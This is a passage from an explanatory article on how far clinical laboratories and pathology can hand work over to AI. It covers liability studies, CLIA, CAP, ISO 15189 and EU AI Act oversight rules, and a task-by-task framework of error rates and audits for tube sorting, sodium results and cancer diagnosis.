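Limited oversight, even a doctor's review of the AI's output, reduced blame on the hospital so little that the change could be due to chance. People blamed the hospital about as little as for a doctor's own error only when the doctor had made an independent assessment. The effect of an independent assessment on legal action was less certain, because the difference from AI alone could be due to chance.

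The participants judged invented events and rated only the hospital, so the study does not show how they would have divided the blame among doctor, hospital and developer. Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, concludes that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. Laboratories should be careful with this advice, because people reacted to how involved the doctor was, not to whether that involvement reduced errors. A laboratory that added reviewers only to avoid blame could release more faulty results.

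Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues on how mock jurors judge a doctor's liability. All 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed although AI had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterward.

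Nearly 75% of the jurors who were told of a single reading decided the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those told of two. The university describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist, but by these figures they were about 40% more likely. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the jurors were giving the radiologist credit for an extra reading that had not helped the patient.

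The result is one more reason for laboratory staff to record their own answer before they see the AI's, at least for judgments such as identifying a cell. But fear of liability can also distort decisions. Baird warns that radiologists have an incentive not to contradict AI, because a plaintiff can use the disagreement against them if they turn out to be wrong. When radiologists defer to the AI for this reason, patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests. In the laboratory with 10,000 results a day, staff who never dared to overrule a flag would repeat the test or request a new sample for all 198 sound results that the AI holds.

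In earlier work with the same case, the team found that jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. A laboratory that measures how often its AI raises false flags may therefore find it easier to defend a technologist who reasonably overruled one.

Courts have decided few cases on liability for AI errors, so most guidance still comes from expert opinion. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the professional responsible when AI makes a suggestion and a person confirms or rejects it. If such tools become standard, a physician could also be negligent for not using one. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* says it is unresolved how the pathologist, the institution and the developer should share responsibility for a wrong diagnosis. When software releases a result that nobody has read,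 there is no reviewer to hold responsible, so claims would more likely target the laboratory and the vendor.

### What the rules require

In the US, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) require laboratories that test patients' specimens to validate a test system before using it and to monitor it afterward. ADLM notes that these rules do not explicitly address AI. But they do require a qualified person to sign every tissue pathology report, so software cannot lawfully issue a cancer diagnosis from a biopsy by itself.

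CAP also accredits laboratories and inspects them against checklists. The consultant's blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) reports that CAP revised the digital pathology section of the 2025 checklist edition to cover algorithms and AI, and that CAP puts clinical AI under the laboratory director's oversight.

Many laboratories seek accreditation under ISO 15189:2022, the international standard for medical laboratories. It permits automatic release of results if the laboratory has validated the criteria and can quickly suspend the system. The people responsible for authorizing results must also understand the criteria. A rule such as "hold the potassium if the serum is hemolyzed" is easy to understand, but a neural network is much harder. A laboratory could perhaps meet the requirement by documenting the model's inputs, thresholds and measured error rates, but an assessor might reasonably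 ask for more.

Under separate rules for manufacturers, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve an AI device together with a plan for future changes to it. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A legal update can still alter which results the AI holds, so the laboratory has to test it locally.

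In the European Union, the regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices applies to software with a diagnostic purpose as well as to analyzers and reagents. It requires manufacturers to show that their products perform as intended. Hospitals may build their own software under an exemption, subject to conditions that include the laboratory's compliance with ISO 15189 or equivalent national rules.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI diagnostic devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. It also mentions the danger of relying too much on the output. Under Article 26, organizations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months,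 whereas the British X-ray monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days. Neither article requires a person to check every output of a diagnostic system. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as diagnostic devices.

US regulators are considering changes but have not made any. On July 16, 2026, two of the federal agencies responsible for CLIA asked for comments by September 14 on updating its regulations. According to Clinical Lab Products, they asked how laboratories verify software performance and whether the rules should cover automation and cloud analytics. Mondaq's *The Future Of Lab Compliance* (2026) adds that they asked specifically about AI that helps interpret tissue slides. National Law Review's *CLIA at a Crossroads* (2026) stresses that the request does not amend any existing requirement.

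Among the professional bodies, ADLM wants Congress to write AI into the law explicitly, while CAP considers CLIA an adequate baseline and wants its rules to stay neutral about technology. Both want laboratories to validate and monitor AI under their existing quality systems, so the practical difference for an ordinary laboratory may be small.

It matters more for companies that analyze data or images without handling specimens, and the regulators asked whether CLIA should apply to them. One of the two agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, has proposed in a payment rule that certain algorithmic analyses of test results do not count as diagnostic tests, so organizations without CLIA certification could perform them. ADLM wants the agency to withdraw the proposal, arguing that a payment rule is the wrong place to decide how much oversight these analyses need. This is a good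 objection because, under the proposal, the same model could be subject to CLIA's quality requirements in a hospital laboratory but not at an outside company, although a wrong answer would do the patient the same harm.

### Replacing a check, a task or a profession

Software replaces a check when it approves a sodium result that a technologist used to read. It replaces a task when it grades every serum sample from a photograph and nobody looks at the tubes. To replace the profession, it would also have to find out why an analyzer gives false readings, evaluate new reagent lots, teach trainees, advise physicians, audit the results it releases and take responsibility for them.

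Both sides of the debate sometimes confuse these levels. A person need not read every potassium value just because AI cannot run a laboratory. A network's success at finding mix-ups also does not show that a laboratory can do without the people who find out whose blood is in the tube. Studies of laboratory AI have so far compared it with people on single checks and tasks, so they provide no evidence for replacing the profession.

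Replacing enough checks can still reduce the number of people a laboratory needs. If staff spent one minute on each of 10,000 results a day, they would need 167 hours. If software released the clear ones, staff would need 14 hours to review the 278 held results at three minutes each and 15 hours to audit 90 released results at ten minutes each, a reduction of more than 80%. Laboratories that use autoverification already save much of this time, so a trained model would save them less.

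### Deciding task by task

A laboratory can decide how much to delegate by asking four questions about each task:

- Does the AI make fewer errors alone than with a reviewer, on this laboratory's own cases?
- How much harm does an error do, and can anyone undo it?
- How likely is someone to notice the error in time?
- Does the laboratory audit what the AI releases?

If staff review does not reduce errors, the laboratory should protect against severe ones with a measure that works, such as a second blood sample before a transfusion. The more severe an error would be and the harder it is to detect, the more proof the laboratory should demand before it lets the AI work alone. By the rule of three, it takes 300 cases without an error to show an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. Without an audit, the laboratory cannot tell whether the AI still performs as it did in the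 test.

US law already requires one audit of this kind for human work. Laboratories must have a qualified person re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that screening staff report as negative, including some chosen at random. Regulators could apply the same principle to results that AI releases, with a percentage that depends on the risk.

The table applies the four questions to three tasks.

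| | Sorting tubes | Releasing a routine sodium result | Diagnosing cancer in a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does review reduce errors? | Hardly, because so few remain | Little, if nothing looks unusual | Probably, especially in grading |
| Harm from an error | Mostly delay | Usually small, occasionally serious | Severe and often permanent |
| Chance of noticing in time | High | Low if the value looks normal | Low |
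| Suitable audit | Count of misrouted tubes | Repeat measurements of random samples | Blind second readings |
| Who decides | AI | AI, with staff handling held results | Pathologist, with AI as a check |

Tube sorting is the easiest case. The robot that Şişman and colleagues tested made a single error, so a human checker would have little to find. If the robot sends a tube to the wrong analyzer, the analyzer can read the barcode and reject it, and staff usually still have the blood. Spinal fluid is an exception, because replacing a lost or spoiled specimen may require another puncture of the patient's back. A laboratory could let the robot sort ordinary blood tubes on its own and have staff carry hard-to-replace specimens by hand.

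Suppose a patient's sodium is 140 mmol/L, in the middle of the normal range, and was 139 the day before. The serum is clear and the analyzer's control results are acceptable. The result could still be wrong, for example because the tube contains another patient's blood, but a technologist would have no reason to doubt it.

If 2 of 1,000 such results are faulty and a reviewer notices one faulty result in ten, reading all 1,000 will stop 0.2 faulty results on average. If the same reviewer needlessly holds 1% of the sound results, about 10 patients will wait longer for a correct value, or 50 for each faulty result stopped. The laboratory should therefore release these results automatically and spend the time on repeat measurements of a random sample, which can reveal analyzer faults that a reviewer cannot see in the number. It also has to check some patients' identity with a new sample to find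 mix-ups.

A sodium of 118 mmol/L needs different handling, even though the test is the same, because it may reflect a medical emergency or a nurse may have drawn the blood next to a sugar-water drip. The software should hold the result, and staff should call the ward at once. A laboratory without an audit should keep using its validated written rules for sodium until it has one, rather than switch to a trained model whose misses nobody would count.

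For a cancer diagnosis, the answers favor leaving the decision to a person. The prostate model that Saraf and colleagues tested found every cancer, but the test included few that are easy to miss, and the model's grades were often wrong. A false diagnosis can lead a surgeon to remove a healthy prostate, and a missed cancer may go unnoticed until it has spread. Ordinary follow-up is unlikely to reveal either error in time, so the laboratory has to look for both with blind second readings.

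AI could take over part of this work sooner than the whole diagnosis, most likely confirming that a biopsy is benign, the equivalent of reporting a normal chest X-ray. To show that it misses fewer than 0.5% of cancers, a model would have to find about 600 in a row, including many small ones, and do at least as well as pathologists on the same slides. In the US, regulators would also have to change the signature rule. For now, the pathologist should record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and a colleague should settle any disagreement before treatment begins.
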